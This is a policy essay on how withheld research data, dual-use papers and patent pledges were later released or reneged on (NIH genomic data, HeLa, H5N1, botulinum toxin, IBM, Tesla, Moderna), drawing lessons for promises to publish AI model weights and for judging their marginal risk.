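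The NIH had closed the files while it studied the problem, without saying what finding would lead it to reopen them. When it did reopen them, the danger remained, and genetic profiles from consumer testing companies, which the method could exploit, had become far more common. The agency and its advisers had mainly changed how they weighed a small risk against a large benefit, and they could have done so much earlier. In 2009, David Karp, a physician and genetics researcher in Texas, had suggested instead telling donors about the risk and letting them decide.

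### The HeLa genome

HeLa cells come from the tumour of Henrietta Lacks, a Black American woman who died of cervical cancer in 1951. Her doctors took the cells without asking her, and laboratories have grown them ever since. They have contributed to more than 70,000 publications, according to *HeLa-CCL2 cell heterogeneity studied by single-cell DNA and RNA sequencing*. On March 11, 2013, a team at the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg published a detailed genome of one HeLa line. No one had released such a genome before, according to *The Genomic and Transcriptomic Landscape of a HeLa Cell Line* (Landry, Pyl and colleagues, 2013). The team put the sequence in a public database, as geneticists expected it to.

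The cells have changed greatly over decades in laboratories, but they still carry much of the DNA that Lacks passed to her children and grandchildren. Most genomes are published without a name, but millions of people knew that this one came from Lacks. The laboratory had said publicly that nobody could infer anything about the family from the data. Rebecca Skloot, who wrote the best-known book about Lacks, then reported that a scientist had run the sequence through a public website and obtained a page of information about inherited traits and health risks.

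No law required the family's consent, and no one had asked for it. When relatives objected, the Heidelberg team voluntarily took the data down. The NIH had a direct interest because it had funded a second HeLa genome, at the University of Washington, which was close to publication. Its director, Francis Collins, and his deputy Kathy Hudson met the family several times over the following months and reached an agreement that August. Both genomes went into the NIH's controlled-access database. Applicants had to limit their use to medical research and agree not to contact the family. Two of Lacks's relatives joined the group that reviewed requests.

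The restriction has no end date. The privacy threat was more direct than in the pooled data, because a person could learn something about a known family without any other genetic information. Restricting access reduced this threat only partly. Some people may have kept copies of the first release, and other laboratories had already published enough partial HeLa data for a skilled researcher to piece together much of the genome. The NIH could require only the scientists it funded to use the controlled database, and had to ask everyone else to cooperate.

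The agreement probably did little harm to science, because any scientist with a medical purpose could apply for access. It mainly gave the family a say that nobody had offered them in 1951 or in 2013. Giving them that say is a good reason for controlled access even where the secrecy is incomplete. A condition for reopening the data would have made little sense, because the family objected to other people deciding for them, which new laboratory results would not change.

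### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 influenza mostly infects birds and rarely people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections. Scientists did not know whether it could spread easily between mammals. That year Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin each reported altered viruses that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. The NIH had funded both studies. The two scientists submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* and expected to publish them in full.

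The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts on research that could be misused, to review the manuscripts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the main conclusions without the details that would let someone recreate the viruses. It feared deliberate misuse. *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies* (Butler and Ledford, 2012) reports that the board also feared an accident if more laboratories took up the work. The advice was not binding, but the NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, according to *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*, from the news service of CIDRAP, an infectious-disease research centre at the University of Minnesota.

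Redaction would have worked best if health officials and flu researchers could have obtained the missing details privately, but nobody had a workable system for that, and many of the obstacles were legal. In February 2012 the World Health Organization convened experts to discuss the studies. They saw unpublished data, heard clarifications from the authors, and preferred full publication after a delay to quick publication with parts missing. Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and the US government asked the board to review them again.

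The board met on March 29 and 30 and voted unanimously in favour of publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The board's general standard was to favour open publication unless others could directly misuse the information to cause serious harm soon, or the potential harm was too great for any benefit to justify.

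The majority thought the revised papers did not meet that standard because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. New field evidence suggested the findings could help health officials monitor the virus in animals and choose vaccines. The majority also worried that other countries would stop sharing flu information if the United States seemed to be hiding results that mattered to their health.

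The six dissenters, by contrast, thought that the viruses in Fouchier's paper appeared to be both transmissible and as dangerous as the original strain, and that the paper would help someone misuse them in the near term. They also doubted the paper's benefits, because natural viruses might evolve along a different path and existing surveillance was too weak to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

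The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on April 20, according to NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities*. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Whether the hazard was real remains disputed, because the board split over what the same manuscript showed, and a direct test would have been reckless. The board's first recommendation rested on incomplete information, since the authors' clarifications changed many members' minds. The delay probably gave little protection. Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so only the details were secret, and those came out within months. The delay did hold up any use that health officials could have made of the work, a loss that the majority thought significant, over the dissenters' view that it was small.

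Both sides agreed on the need for a secure way to share sensitive findings. The board also repeated an earlier warning that reviewers should consider such dangers early in a project, before there is a manuscript to publish. AI developers have a similar timing problem when they promise to release a model before testing it.

### The botulinum toxin sequence

Bacteria produce botulinum toxin, the most poisonous substance known, and the US government stockpiles antitoxins in case of an attack. Scientists knew of seven types until October 2013, when a team under Stephen Arnon at the California Department of Public Health reported an eighth. They had found it in a sample from a baby with botulism, and the antitoxins they tried did not stop it. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* normally required authors to put gene sequences in a public database and cite the entry, but it let this team leave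 the sequence out.

The scientists who found a new botulinum toxin intended to keep its genetic sequence secret until someone had developed an effective antitoxin, according to CIDRAP's *Scientists find new botulinum toxin, withhold genetic details*. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom the editors consulted, supported them in GBH's *Why Scientists Held Back Details On A Unique Botulinum Toxin* (2014), pointing out that there would be no defence if someone misused the toxin.

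The team consulted several government agencies but seems to have made the decision itself. GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) reports that the editors agreed to a request from Arnon. In a letter to the journal, *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin*, Korch (2014) denied any official recommendation to withhold the sequence or official condition on publishing the paper.

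Other laboratories with federal clearance later received the bacterium itself, under the rules for handling dangerous germs. One group, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the University of Wisconsin, reported in June 2015 that existing antitoxins completely blocked the new toxin in mice and in cells, according to CIDRAP. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC work, guessed that the California team had used an older, less potent military antitoxin.

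Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already published the sequence in December 2014, six months before anyone published evidence that a treatment worked. They had determined it independently and knew of the CDC's early results. In effect they applied the California team's condition, but outsiders could not check whether it had been met until June 2015.

The toxin was dangerous, but the reason for secrecy was mistaken, since a treatment had existed all along. The California team could not have known that from its own tests, and if the toxin had been untreatable, fourteen months of secrecy would have been valuable. But restricting access also delayed the discovery of the mistake. Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chairman of the NSABB, praised the team for its sense of responsibility, but thought it could have sent the strain to other laboratories sooner, perhaps even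 before publishing, and shared the sequence in confidence with researchers working on treatments.

Keim added that scientists must not obstruct competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons when public health is at stake. To prevent this, he suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the research, or setting a release date. The California department replied that it had acted carefully in an unusual situation and had handed control of the strain to the federal government.

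### Whether a stated condition helped

Only the botulinum team said in advance what would end the secrecy.

| Data | Withheld from | Stated condition for reopening | Reopened | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH summary data | August 2008 | None | From November 2018, for most studies | Public consultation and no reported misuse |
| HeLa genome | March 2013 | None | No | Family agreed to controlled access only |
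| H5N1 papers | December 2011 | None | May and June 2012 | New information from the authors and a second review |
| Botulinum sequence | October 2013 | An effective antitoxin | December 2014 | FDA's own sequencing, after unpublished CDC tests |

The toxin data, withheld under a stated condition for release, came out after fourteen months, while the NIH's files, withheld without one, took ten years. This suggests that a stated condition helps, but the H5N1 papers came out even sooner without one. The researchers badly wanted to publish, two leading journals were waiting, and an outside board could reconsider its advice. Researchers who wanted the NIH's summary data had no comparable body to appeal to, and they had less reason to press for change because they could apply for access.

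The botulinum condition probably helped because it made clear to other scientists which experiment would settle the matter. It would have achieved much less if the California team had remained the only one with the bacterium, because nobody else could have run the experiment. Even when the condition was met, that team did not release its own sequence. An AI developer that withholds weights until a danger has passed is in a stronger position than the California team was, since outsiders cannot recreate a leading model as the FDA recreated the sequence. Its condition therefore achieves little unless someone independent can test the model.

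### Limits by country and by pathogen

Controlled access is often the compromise between openness and secrecy, but whoever controls access can withdraw it. On April 2, 2025, the NIH announced that institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela could no longer use its controlled-access databases from April 4 (NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025)). The ban covered 21 databases on subjects such as cancer and genetic variation, according to University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred* (2025). It also ended projects already under way, an NIH spokesperson confirmed in Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*.

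The NIH was following an executive order and a Justice Department rule meant to keep Americans' sensitive personal data from foreign adversaries. That danger is plausible, since a hostile government might combine genetic records with other information about particular people. But in its notice the NIH cited no misuse by the researchers it excluded and set no condition for readmitting them. Committees had approved these scientists' projects, but the scientists lost access within two days because of where they worked. The restriction has since spread to universities. In October 2026 UCLA announced a review process for data its staff share with certain countries, according to the Daily Bruin's *UCLA to limit data sharing with ‘countries of concern’* (2026).

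The NIH gave much more notice of a broader change. In December 2025 it proposed making controlled access the default for human genomic data from research it supports, and invited comments until March 18, 2026 (NIH (2025)). Scientists could still share the data openly if participants had explicitly consented and their institution judged the risk very low. Institutions would have to assess the risk of data they had already shared, but would not have to restrict those data. The agency suggested that summary results might typically stay open, so the proposal would not necessarily reverse the 2018 decision.

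Other recent proposals aim to limit the misuse of biological AI models, which learn from data such as gene sequences and protein structures. These models may help design vaccines, but they might also help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose that governments and research funders restrict access to a narrow set of pathogen data that could contribute most to such misuse. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes controlling access to the models themselves, based on the risk of the tool and checks on who the user is.

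Jaime Yassif of NTI argues for focusing restrictions on the very large datasets that scientists will generate in the coming years. Restricting future data takes nothing away from people who already have data, and no copies are in circulation. But she considers it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough or would have to cover much more of biology.

Access controls could seriously delay the response to an emergency. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who admires the five-level scheme, asks how the scheme would have worked at the start of the pandemic. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days. If the developers had needed a committee's approval first, each day of review would have delayed the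 vaccines.

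## Patent pledges and what happened when companies changed their minds

Funders, committees and journals had some control over most of the genetic data in the last two sections. A company that promises to share its own property usually has no such oversight, and it often makes the promise because openness suits its business at the time. Companies have been making patent pledges for more than twenty years, and several have tried to narrow or escape them. Whether they succeeded usually depended on a few words in the original pledge.

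### How a pledge differs from a licence

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, normally for twenty years from the application. The owner enforces this right by suing. A licence allows a particular person to use the invention, usually for a fee and on agreed terms.

In a patent pledge, the owner publicly promises either not to sue over certain patents or to license them cheaply. Users sign nothing and need not identify themselves to the owner. The patent stays in force, so the owner can still sue anyone the pledge doesn't cover, or sell the patent. Contreras describes pledges as a middle ground between the public domain and exclusive property.

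An owner who wanted everyone to have an invention could stop paying the renewal fees and let the patent lapse. Ehrnsperger and Tietze (2019), in *Motives for Patent Pledges*, interviewed 30 experts to find out why firms make pledges instead, since outsiders struggle to decide whether to trust pledges. One reason is that owners can still use pledged patents against people who sue them. Firms also hope to gain from other people's use of the technology. IBM sold machines and services that ran open-source software, and Tesla stood to benefit if more companies built electric cars and charging stations.

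### Whom the pledge protects: IBM and Tesla

In January 2005 IBM published a list of 500 US patents and wrote that it "hereby commits not to assert" any of them against the development, use or distribution of open-source software. The word "hereby" made this an immediate commitment rather than a statement of plans. IBM's definition of open-source software, reproduced in the Linux Foundation's *IBM's open source patent pledge*, required source code that anyone could inspect and a licence that let people copy, modify and distribute the software without paying. IBM accepted every licence that the Open Source Initiative had certified by January 11, 2005, so programmers could check whether the pledge covered them.

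IBM's one exception was that it could withdraw the pledge from anyone who filed a lawsuit asserting patents or other intellectual property against open-source software, as Computerworld New Zealand reported. According to InformationWeek's *IBM Grants Open-Source Developers Use Of 500 Patents*, IBM wanted to stop people from using its patents freely while attacking open-source software with their own. At the time, the software company SCO was suing IBM and several companies that used Linux.

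The pledge also covered only the listed patents. Open Source Risk Management, a firm that assessed legal risks for users of open-source software, pointed out in Linux Today's *OSRM* that IBM could still assert its many other patents against the same programs.

The dispute over the pledge began with Hercules, an open-source program that imitates an IBM mainframe on ordinary computers. A French company, TurboHercules, wanted to sell it commercially and asked IBM to let customers run IBM's mainframe operating system on it. IBM refused. In March 2010, IBM sent TurboHercules a list of patents it thought relevant to the program, including two of the 500 it had pledged. Florian Müller, a campaigner against software patents, accused IBM of breaking its promise.

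IBM told the Wall Street Journal that the pledge applied to "qualified" open-source individuals and companies, and that it doubted TurboHercules was one of them because TurboHercules belonged to organisations funded by IBM's competitors. In *Another IBM statement*, corbet (2010), an editor of the Linux news site LWN, commented that this read "a bit less well" than IBM's earlier explanation. In 2005 IBM had defined the beneficiaries by their software's licence, without mentioning users' motives or allies, and Hercules had a certified licence. TurboHercules had also complained about IBM to the European Commission, but the pledge's exception did not apply because it covered lawsuits asserting intellectual property against open-source software, and this was a competition complaint.

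IBM's other answer, which the Linux Foundation published, was that it stood by the pledge and would not sue any open-source software for infringing any of the 500 patents. IBM was taking "assert" to mean "sue". Lawyers often use the word more broadly, to include a letter warning that a product infringes, and a small company that receives such a letter may give up long before anyone sues. IBM never sued, so it kept its word in the narrow sense, but in the broader sense it came close to breaking it by listing the patents, although it did so in reply to a question from TurboHercules. IBM's definition of open-source software made the "qualified" reading hard to defend, and many of the people who were angry were its customers and partners.

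Tesla's pledge was looser at first. On June 12, 2014, Elon Musk wrote in a blog post that Tesla "will not initiate patent lawsuits" against anyone who, "in good faith", wanted to use its technology. In Fortune's *The one asterisk on Tesla's patent giveaway* (2014), the patent lawyer James Love noted that Tesla could still sue a company it thought was not acting in good faith. Asked what "good faith" meant, Musk said Tesla was "looking for common sense and fairness", according to JD Supra's *Take Off Every Zig*. That answer was too vague for a carmaker to safely spend several years designing a vehicle that used Tesla's technology.

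Tesla later published a formal Patent Pledge on its website. It promises not to sue anyone over work on electric vehicles and the equipment that goes with them "for so long as such party is acting in good faith", words that Mondaq, a site for law firms' articles, quotes. Tesla defines good faith by listing what would end it. A company loses the protection if it or an affiliate has done any of the following:

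- asserted any patent or other intellectual property right against Tesla, or asserted a patent against anyone else over electric-vehicle technology
- challenged the validity of a Tesla patent
- sold a knock-off, meaning a product that copies the look of a Tesla product or suggests that Tesla endorses it

Helping someone else to do these things can also count, as can having a financial stake in a patent claim or challenge.

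Tesla's definition of good faith is far clearer than "common sense and fairness", and outsiders can usually check whether a company has sued someone or challenged a patent. A start-up with no patents gives up almost nothing by accepting these terms, but a large carmaker would have to stop enforcing its own electric-vehicle patents against anyone in the industry. *Biting the Hand That Feeds You* (2016), a law journal note on the original blog post, had proposed that courts treat any conduct as good faith except suing Tesla for infringement, but Tesla's definition excludes much more.

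Tesla also calls the pledge a "standstill" and states that it is neither a licence nor a waiver of past claims. A company that stops meeting the conditions may therefore have to pay for what it did while protected. Still, only the user's conduct can end the protection. Tesla describes the pledge as irrevocable, so a change in its own strategy should not end it.

### A pledge that nobody broke and few people used

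In January 2008 IBM, Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony set up the Eco-Patent Commons, a shared list of patents on environmentally friendly inventions that anyone could use free of charge. Other large companies joined, and the list grew to 248 patents covering 94 inventions. The members ended the scheme in 2016.

Contreras, Hall and Helmers (2018), in *Green Technology Diffusion*, surveyed the companies that had taken part in the Eco-Patent Commons and used patent data to test whether pledging had spread the inventions. Patent applicants cite the earlier patents their inventions build on, so researchers can compare how often later patents cite pledged patents and similar unpledged ones. An earlier study by Hall and Helmers (2013) had suggested that the scheme might help valuable green technologies to spread. With several more years of data, the 2018 study found that the scheme had not increased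 the spread of the pledged inventions.

Citations are an imperfect measure because they record only companies that went on to patent something themselves, and miss a factory that simply adopted a cleaner process. The scheme had no record of users to fill the gap, because nobody had to register or report. Contreras and his co-authors count this among the structural and organisational problems that led to the scheme's end. Without such a record, member companies could not show their managers that anyone had benefited. The scheme also offered little help with the practical engineering knowledge that patents leave out.

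A promise to publish weights has an advantage over a patent pledge, since a competent user can run the weights without the developer's help. But the developer, like a company that has pledged its patents, doesn't know who uses them. If a company can't see any benefit from a pledge, the people inside it who want to keep the next one have little evidence to support their case.

### A later owner who wanted more than $1,000

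The Ethernet standard governs most wired computer networks. In 1994 a committee of the IEEE, an engineering association, was choosing a method for two connected devices to automatically settle on the fastest speed both could handle. National Semiconductor offered its own method, on which it was seeking patents. It wrote to the committee that it would license the method to anyone who asked, for a one-time fee of $1,000, if the standard included it. The committee adopted the method, and manufacturers built it into their equipment.

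National sold the patents to Vertical Networks in 1998. In 2002 Vertical told the IEEE that it would replace the $1,000 offer with "reasonable" terms of its own, and began asking manufacturers for much more money. Negotiated Data Solutions, known as N-Data, acquired the patents the next year. N-Data knew about the 1994 letter but refused manufacturers who asked for the promised licence.

By then the manufacturers could not realistically change the method, because new equipment had to work with millions of devices already in use. The industry's reliance on the promise had made the patents more valuable. In 1994 National could have charged only what the method was worth compared with the alternatives, whereas N-Data could base its price on the cost of replacing Ethernet.

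In January 2008 the FTC voted 3 to 2 to bring a complaint against N-Data and settle it. The majority wrote in the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2008) that N-Data had "reneged on a prior licensing commitment" and could therefore raise the price of a technology that almost every American computer owner used. It thought such conduct could do enormous harm to standard-setting. N-Data agreed to an order that barred it from enforcing the patents against anyone to whom it had not first offered a licence based on the 1994 terms (FTC, 2008).

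The FTC majority relied on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive acts. It did not find that N-Data had broken the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. Nor did it need to show that anybody had lied, and National probably did mean its offer in 1994. The case is therefore more useful against a broken openness pledge than the FTC's usual deception cases.

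Both dissenters thought the majority had stretched the law. Majoras (2008), in *Dissenting Statement of Chairman Majoras*, found no basis for antitrust liability and called the use of consumer-protection powers to protect large corporations "insupportable". The companies N-Data had pursued were sophisticated manufacturers with lawyers, and they could have obtained a written licence for $1,000 at any time in the 1990s. The objection has some force, but the offer had no deadline, and an open offer is of little use if everyone must accept it immediately in case the owner withdraws it.

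In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner William E. Kovacic*, Kovacic (2008) questioned the majority's assumption that a case resting only on section 5 would not expose companies to private claims for damages. He argued that many states have similar statutes that private parties can use, and that state courts often follow the FTC's interpretation. Kovacic was chairman by September 2008, when the commission made the order final by a vote of 3 to 1, with him dissenting.

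Because N-Data settled, no court decided whether the majority was right. The case shows that a regulator can hold a later owner to an earlier owner's promise if enough commissioners agree, but it does not let anyone else force them to act.

### Moderna's pandemic pledge

On October 8, 2020, before any Western regulator had authorised a COVID-19 vaccine, Moderna published a statement acknowledging that other vaccines in development might use its technology. It pledged that "while the pandemic continues", it "will not enforce our COVID-19 related patents" against makers of vaccines intended to combat the pandemic. It also offered to license its patents after the pandemic.

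On March 7, 2022, Moderna issued what it called an update to its pledge. It said it would never enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries. Elsewhere, it wrote, vaccine supply was "no longer a barrier to access", and it expected companies using its technology to respect its intellectual property. Its chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, asked that day why Moderna should not be rewarded for its inventions once vaccines were plentiful. In August 2022 Moderna sued Pfizer and BioNTech in the United States and Germany, and it also brought cases in Britain and other European countries. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge had allowed them to make their vaccine until the pandemic ended.

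Mr Justice Richards decided the English part of this question in the High Court of Justice's *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024). He rejected Moderna's argument that its pledge had never covered Pfizer and BioNTech, who were already developing a vaccine and believed they were using their own technology. Moderna had addressed everyone "making vaccines intended to combat the pandemic", and it could have written a narrower pledge. He also held that telling people you will not enforce a patent amounts to consenting to their use of it. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore had a defence for as long as the consent lasted, even though they had not relied on that consent.

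They lost on how long the pledge lasted. Moderna's statement ended with a paragraph of the kind that listed US companies attach to their press releases. A 1995 statute protects companies from certain shareholder lawsuits if they identify predictions as "forward-looking statements" and add suitable warnings. Moderna's paragraph expressly covered its position on enforcing its patents, listed "will" among the words that mark such statements, and described the statements as "neither promises nor guarantees". The judge accepted that this was largely boilerplate, but thought a reasonable reader would still take it into account. He concluded that Moderna had reserved the right to change its mind and had exercised that right in March 2022.

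Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the consent was irrevocable because the pledge was an offer they had accepted by making vaccines, which formed a contract under the law of Massachusetts, where Moderna is based. The judge found that Moderna had made no offer, because a company that disclaims any promise does not show an intention to be bound. He also found no acceptance and no consideration, since Pfizer and BioNTech were continuing work they had already begun. Their second argument, that Moderna had waived its rights under US federal law, failed because the pledge was at most a temporary agreement not to sue, which Moderna could withdraw until someone had materially changed position in reliance on it. Pfizer and BioNTech had conceded that they did not rely on it; they had chosen their vaccine and signed a contract for 30 million doses with the British government three months before Moderna's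 statement.

Moderna did not have to give notice either. Its consent ended the day it published the update, whereas genome laboratories had more than a year between the NIH's draft of its 2014 policy and the date the policy took effect. Moderna did not seek damages for earlier sales, but it reserved the right to argue that those sales had given Pfizer and BioNTech a head start.

Contreras (2024), in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*, welcomed the finding that the pledge had legal effect but thought the judge had given its closing paragraph far too much weight. In his view, that paragraph was there to protect Moderna from disappointed shareholders and almost certainly played no part in how Moderna conceived the pledge. He warned that if companies can withdraw pledges at will, people will stop trusting them, including in industries that depend on them, such as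 telecommunications and computing. He had also argued that reliance should be easy to prove, because Pfizer would have priced its vaccine differently if it had expected to pay Moderna a royalty. Pfizer and BioNTech did not make that case in England.

The judge answered the wider worry by saying that the pledge was still useful, because a manufacturer that needed certainty could read it, see that Moderna was well disposed, and ask for a contract. That is true of a large drug company with months to negotiate, but it reduces a public pledge to an invitation to make private deals. By the same reasoning, a listed AI developer could write "we will publish the weights in June" and cancel the promise with a standard paragraph at the foot of the page, so readers would need to check that paragraph to know whether they have a pledge or a statement of intent.

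The judgment concerned only British patents. In August 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld the patent that Pfizer and BioNTech had infringed (Goodwin, *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech*, 2025), so Moderna can claim damages for British sales after March 2022 (The Sun, *Pfizer, BioNTech lose UK appeal in Moderna patent case*). A German court also ruled in March 2025 that the two companies owed Moderna damages.

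No US court has ruled on the pledge. In April 2024 Judge Richard Stearns of the federal court in Massachusetts paused the case while a US patent office tribunal reviewed two of the three patents. The tribunal rejected the claims of both in March 2025, and Moderna appealed. The case was still on hold in August 2026, according to Big Molecule Watch's *Vaccine Patent Litigation*. If it resumes, the judge may have to decide whether the pledge gave competitors an implied licence, as Crowell & Moring's *USPTO Finds Claims of Two of Moderna's mRNA Patents Unpatentable* notes. He need not agree with the English court, which relied on expert witnesses to predict how American judges would probably rule.

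Moderna is now on the other side of the argument. CureVac, a German vaccine company that BioNTech bought in December 2025, sued Moderna over ten patents in April 2026, and Moderna responded by citing a broken promise not to assert patents, according to ip fray's *Moderna calls itself the “true innovator”* (2026).

### "While the pandemic continues"

Even without the closing paragraph, the two sides would have disagreed about when Moderna's pledge expired. Moderna argued that the pandemic ended in each country once vaccine supply stopped limiting access. By that test, it ended in Britain in July 2021, when clinics were throwing away surplus doses. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that it ended on May 5, 2023, when the World Health Organization (WHO) was advised that COVID-19 was no longer an international public health emergency. In the 22 months between those dates, Pfizer and BioNTech sold tens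 of billions of dollars' worth of vaccine worldwide.

The judge rejected Moderna's date because it would be odd for a pandemic, which affects the whole world, to end country by country, and because nobody knew in October 2020 whether vaccines would work well enough to end it. But he did not think the WHO's date followed from the text either, since Moderna had not mentioned the WHO or its emergency declaration. He concluded that the pledge gave "no objectively clear definition" of the pandemic's end. If forced to choose, he preferred the WHO's date because it was at least based on the state of the pandemic worldwide. The uncertainty also counted against Pfizer and BioNTech, since a company that leaves such an important term open probably does not intend to be bound.

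Part of the difficulty was that no one is responsible for declaring a pandemic over. The WHO declares and ends international emergencies, which is a related but different decision. President Joe Biden said on television in September 2022 that the pandemic was over, but the WHO kept its emergency in place for eight more months. A vaccine maker needed to know when its work would start to infringe, and could have found good support for several different dates.

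Moderna could have avoided most of this by writing "until the WHO ends its emergency declaration". That declaration had been in force for eight months when Moderna made the pledge. The WHO's decision also depends on expert judgement and might have come later than Moderna liked, but the WHO was not selling a vaccine. Because the pledge didn't say who would decide whether its condition had been met, Moderna decided first, and it stood to earn money if the answer was yes.

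Moderna's decision was reasonable in some respects. It made the pledge so that patents would not obstruct vaccine supply, and by March 2022 supply was plentiful in rich countries. It kept the promise, and even extended it, for countries where supply might still be short. But Moderna had promised not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, and it then applied a different test, whether there was a shortage, without stating that the pandemic was over. Companies that promise to publish a model once its successor is "stable", as xAI did with Grok 2, leave themselves the same freedom to choose the test.

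### Buyers and enforcers

The table compares the promises by their wording, what could end them, what happened or would happen if the owner sold the patents, and who could enforce the promises.

| Promise | Operative words | What could end it | If the patents changed hands | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2005 | "Hereby commits not to assert" 500 patents against open-source software | The user suing over open-source software | The operative sentence commits only IBM | A user, as a defence; public criticism sufficed in 2010 |
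| Tesla, formal pledge | No lawsuits while the user is "acting in good faith" | The user's own conduct, as listed | Any buyer must publicly accept the same terms | A user, as a defence |
| Eco-Patent Commons, 2008 | Free use of listed green patents | Members closed the scheme in 2016 | No known dispute | No known case |
| National Semiconductor, 1994 | A licence for a one-time fee of $1,000 | No end date | A later owner demanded more | The FTC, which acted by 3 votes to 2 |
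| Moderna, 2020 | "Will not enforce" while the pandemic continues | The end of the pandemic, undefined; on the English reading, Moderna's change of mind | Not mentioned | A user, as a defence; worked for 17 months |

Selling a patent can easily free it from a pledge, whether or not the seller intends this. A buyer is normally bound by existing licences, but a pledge may not be a licence. If it is only a consent that the owner can withdraw, as the English court held in Moderna's case, a buyer can presumably withdraw it too. Mondaq's *Tesla's Patent Pledge* raised the worry that a company buying Tesla's patents might enforce them in full despite Musk's promise.

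In its formal pledge, Tesla undertakes to transfer a patent only to a party that publicly declares itself bound by the same terms and imposes them on the next buyer. The declaration gives users a promise from the new owner, so they do not have to argue that the old owner's promise still applies. National's 1994 letter had no such clause, and a federal agency supplied one fourteen years later. Contreras's market-reliance theory would bind later buyers without a clause, but it remains a proposal.

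Promises to release weights have a version of this problem. If another company buys the developer outright, the developer's obligations continue, but its new parent may have no interest in openness. If the buyer takes only the unreleased model, the promise stays with the developer, which no longer has a model to release. The developer could address this in its pledge, as Tesla did with its patents, by committing to sell the model only to a buyer that publicly agrees to release it.

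Users of Tesla's patents, open-source programmers using IBM's, and Pfizer could each cite a pledge as a defence if sued, but people waiting for a developer to release model weights cannot use a promise that way. N-Data's targets could also have fought in court, yet it took a regulator to secure the original price for the whole industry. For a promise to publish something that only the developer has, the closest equivalent would be a regulator or contract partner with the right to demand publication.

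## When a hazard is serious enough to justify withholding weights

A regulator that could demand publication would eventually face a developer that called its model too dangerous to publish. The developer could be right about the danger and still have no good reason to withhold the model, because almost any capable model can help someone do harm, as can a library. The regulator would therefore have to ask how much harm this release would add.

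### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Suppose a new model gives clear instructions for making a poison. If a free model already gives equally good instructions, publishing the new one adds little risk, even if its test results look alarming. If no existing model or tool gives comparable instructions, nearly all of the danger is new.

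Whether a hazard is serious enough to justify withholding weights depends on the baseline, and Zhang observes that evaluators often struggle to agree on one. A developer that compares its model with a search engine will find nearly any leading model dangerous, and one that uses the best closed model will find nearly any open model harmless. For a decision about weights, the useful baseline is what a malicious person can already use, which is mainly the models anyone can download, plus whatever help they can get from hosted models despite the safeguards.

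By that measure, the baseline is already high in some fields. The safety non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, and found it only a few months behind leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks. The model refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in the test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Meta's biological tests of Muse Spark gave weak grounds for withholding its weights, because an open model had scored higher on the hardest biological steps.

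Marginal risk also changes with time. A model that adds a great deal of risk in April may add none by September, because other developers have released equally capable models. A finding of high marginal risk is therefore a reason to withhold the weights temporarily, and the developer has to keep checking whether the finding still holds.

The argument for withholding a promised model combines four claims:

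1. The model would let people do severe harm that they cannot already do.
2. The safeguards that prevent this on the developer's own servers would not survive release.
3. The developer could not undo the release if it went badly.
4. Waiting would give people time to protect themselves.

The argument for withholding weights depends on safeguards not surviving release, the weights being impossible to recall, and waiting providing some protection. If the safeguards survived release, the developer could publish the model with them in place. If it could recall the weights, it could publish them and watch what happened. If waiting provided no protection, the same harm would arrive later, and everyone would have lost the benefits in the meantime.

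### Evidence from biology

The evidence that models add a severe capability in biology is mixed. Some of it comes from OpenAI's 2025 tests of gpt-oss, in which researchers fine-tuned the model on biology tasks with web access, as an attacker might. Zhang reports that on a test of laboratory troubleshooting and the practical know-how scientists rarely write down, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI scored about the same, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological help already available, and released it.

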